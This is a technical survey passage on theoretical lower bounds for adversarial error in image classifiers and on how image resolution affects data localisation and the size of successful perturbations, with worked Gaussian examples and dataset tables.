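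Suppose we have 2,000 images from each of two classes and can find 200 pairs of images from different classes that are at most 2r apart, with no image in more than one pair. Every classifier must then fail under attack on at least 200 of the 4,000 images, or 5%. If 200 is the largest possible number of such pairs, some classifier fails on exactly 200. For general distributions, the lowest possible adversarial error is (1 − C)/2, where C is the smallest fraction of one class's probability that must move farther than 2r when all of it is moved onto the other class.

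This bound uses the corrupted-instance definition and doesn't depend on the classifier's ordinary error rate. It can therefore apply to a task that a classifier solves perfectly when there is no attack, where concentration bounds on the error region give no information. It also applies at every radius, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues note that concentration bounds are useful only above some minimum radius.

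For Gaussian classes, they solve the problem exactly and show that linear classifiers are optimal. Suppose an input has 10,000 independent coordinates of variance 1, each with mean 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. The best classifier checks whether the sum of the coordinates is positive, and it misclassifies 0.13% of inputs. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.015 raises the lowest possible error to 6.7%. Changes of up to 0.03 raise it to 50%, because they can erase the difference between the classes. If we instead define the correct label as the sign of the sum, the same classifier makes no errors, so its error-region risk is 0 at every radius.

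When the means differ between coordinates, an ℓ∞ attacker with radius r can erase the label information in every coordinate whose mean is smaller than r in absolute value. The most robust classifier therefore ignores those coordinates, even though they help on unperturbed inputs.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (cats and horses in CIFAR-10). Under ℓ2, adversarially trained networks had higher error than the minimum, and the gap grew with the radius, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞, the classes were so far apart that the bound was of little interest.

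Small samples can make this bound far too optimistic for the underlying distribution. Suppose both classes follow the same standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, so that no classifier can do better than guessing. Two random points are typically about 40 apart, and with 2,000 points from each class, even the closest pair from opposite classes will be about 34 apart. The formula then gives a minimum error of 0 for any radius below about 17, although the true minimum is 50%. The formula is exact for the sampled images, and a classifier that memorised them could achieve the minimum on them, but new images may lie much closer to the other class.

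With more than two classes, considering pairs of images is not enough, because an attacker may be able to move images from three classes to the same point and cause two errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to bound the lowest possible error under attack, and adds explicit bounds based on the high-dimensional geometry of each class. It recommends replacing adversarial training with ordinary training on data that already include adversarial changes.

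### How resolution affects robustness

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tests localisation and vulnerability on the same pictures at different resolutions. The three datasets are photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30), and synthetic pictures that the classifier must match to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB).

To measure localisation, the study enclosed each class in a box aligned with its principal components and wrote the volume of the box as exp(−λn), so a larger λ means stronger localisation. As image size increased from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. For VegSeed, the typical side of the box therefore shrank from 0.45 to 0.05, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

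Some of this increase comes from the method. The box requires more images than coordinates, so the study used at least 30,000 images per class, produced by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering each original 36 to 100 times. At 96 × 96 pixels there are 27,648 coordinates, and a sample only slightly larger than that will vary very little in some directions, whatever the data look like. For independent Gaussian coordinates, this effect alone would raise λ by almost 0.4 between the lowest and highest resolutions. The measured increases are between 1.4 and 2.1, so most of the change must come from something else, such as the strong similarity between neighbouring pixels in larger images.

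Localisation this strong makes the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues useless for these images. With λ = 2, the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only for a mean squared change of more than about 0.6 per brightness value, while real attacks need less than 0.001.

The study then trained 192 networks, using four architectures and four kinds of training or defence at each of four resolutions between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400. For each network, it found the mean squared change per brightness value that was enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this mean squared change for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, and the last two columns give the equivalent Euclidean length.

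| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

At the higher resolution, the attacks need 6 to 23 times less squared change per pixel, so they are harder to see. But their total Euclidean length increases, because the larger image has 39 times as many values. For the uniform cube, the existence theorem gives the same Euclidean radius in every dimension, which would reduce the squared change per value by the full factor of 39. The networks' vulnerability per pixel increased by less than that.

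The study also considers attackers who want a particular wrong label. On the uniform cube, if the classifier assigns the chosen label to at least one fifteenth of the volume, the attacker needs to increase the radius by at most about 0.93, however many pixels there are, so the extra change per pixel vanishes as the image grows. In the experiments, the extra squared change needed to reach a chosen label also shrank with resolution. But the theorem for targeted attacks again assumes a density with a fixed maximum, which the measurements of λ contradict, so it cannot explain why the experiments agree with it.

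The study leaves open whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks makes attacks less visible at higher resolutions.
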